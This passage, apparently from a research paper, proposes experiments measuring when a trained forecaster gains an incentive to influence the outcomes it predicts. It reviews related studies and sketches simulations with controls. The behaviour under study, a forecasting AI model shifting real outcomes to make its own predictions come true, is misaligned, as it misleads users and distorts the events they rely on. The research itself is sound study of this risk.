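No published experiment seems to have reduced α step by step, trained a forecaster on noisy outcomes at each value, and measured when the push toward influence disappears. Some studies vary a related quantity. Krueger and colleagues varied the immediate payoff for cooperating, but in their reward formula the effect of the previous move is always one point. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues varied the strength of influence in their loan simulation, but they refitted the model to recorded outcomes, so it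 had no influence term. Oesterheld and colleagues compared worlds with different strengths of influence, but they searched directly for the best-scoring forecast, which avoids the noise of training.

A basic version would take little compute. A researcher could simulate the 90% bills with α set to 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and train a simple forecaster with a score-function update. By the formula, the push should reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 after about 3,600, 40,000 and 360,000 resolutions, respectively. A parallel run that subtracted a group average should show almost no push at any of these values. Another run with α = 0 would reveal any drift caused by the training method itself. Repeating the experiment with a language model would take more compute, but would show whether shared features and changes in exploration raise or lower the number of resolutions needed.

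An experiment with real readers is harder because the researcher can't set α. Markets are a natural place to look for feedback because traders can respond to a forecast immediately. Xu et al. suggest that benchmarks linked to live markets could test for this feedback, but report that existing evaluations have not yet shown that it occurs. Some of those evaluations use historical simulations, in which no trader saw the forecast.
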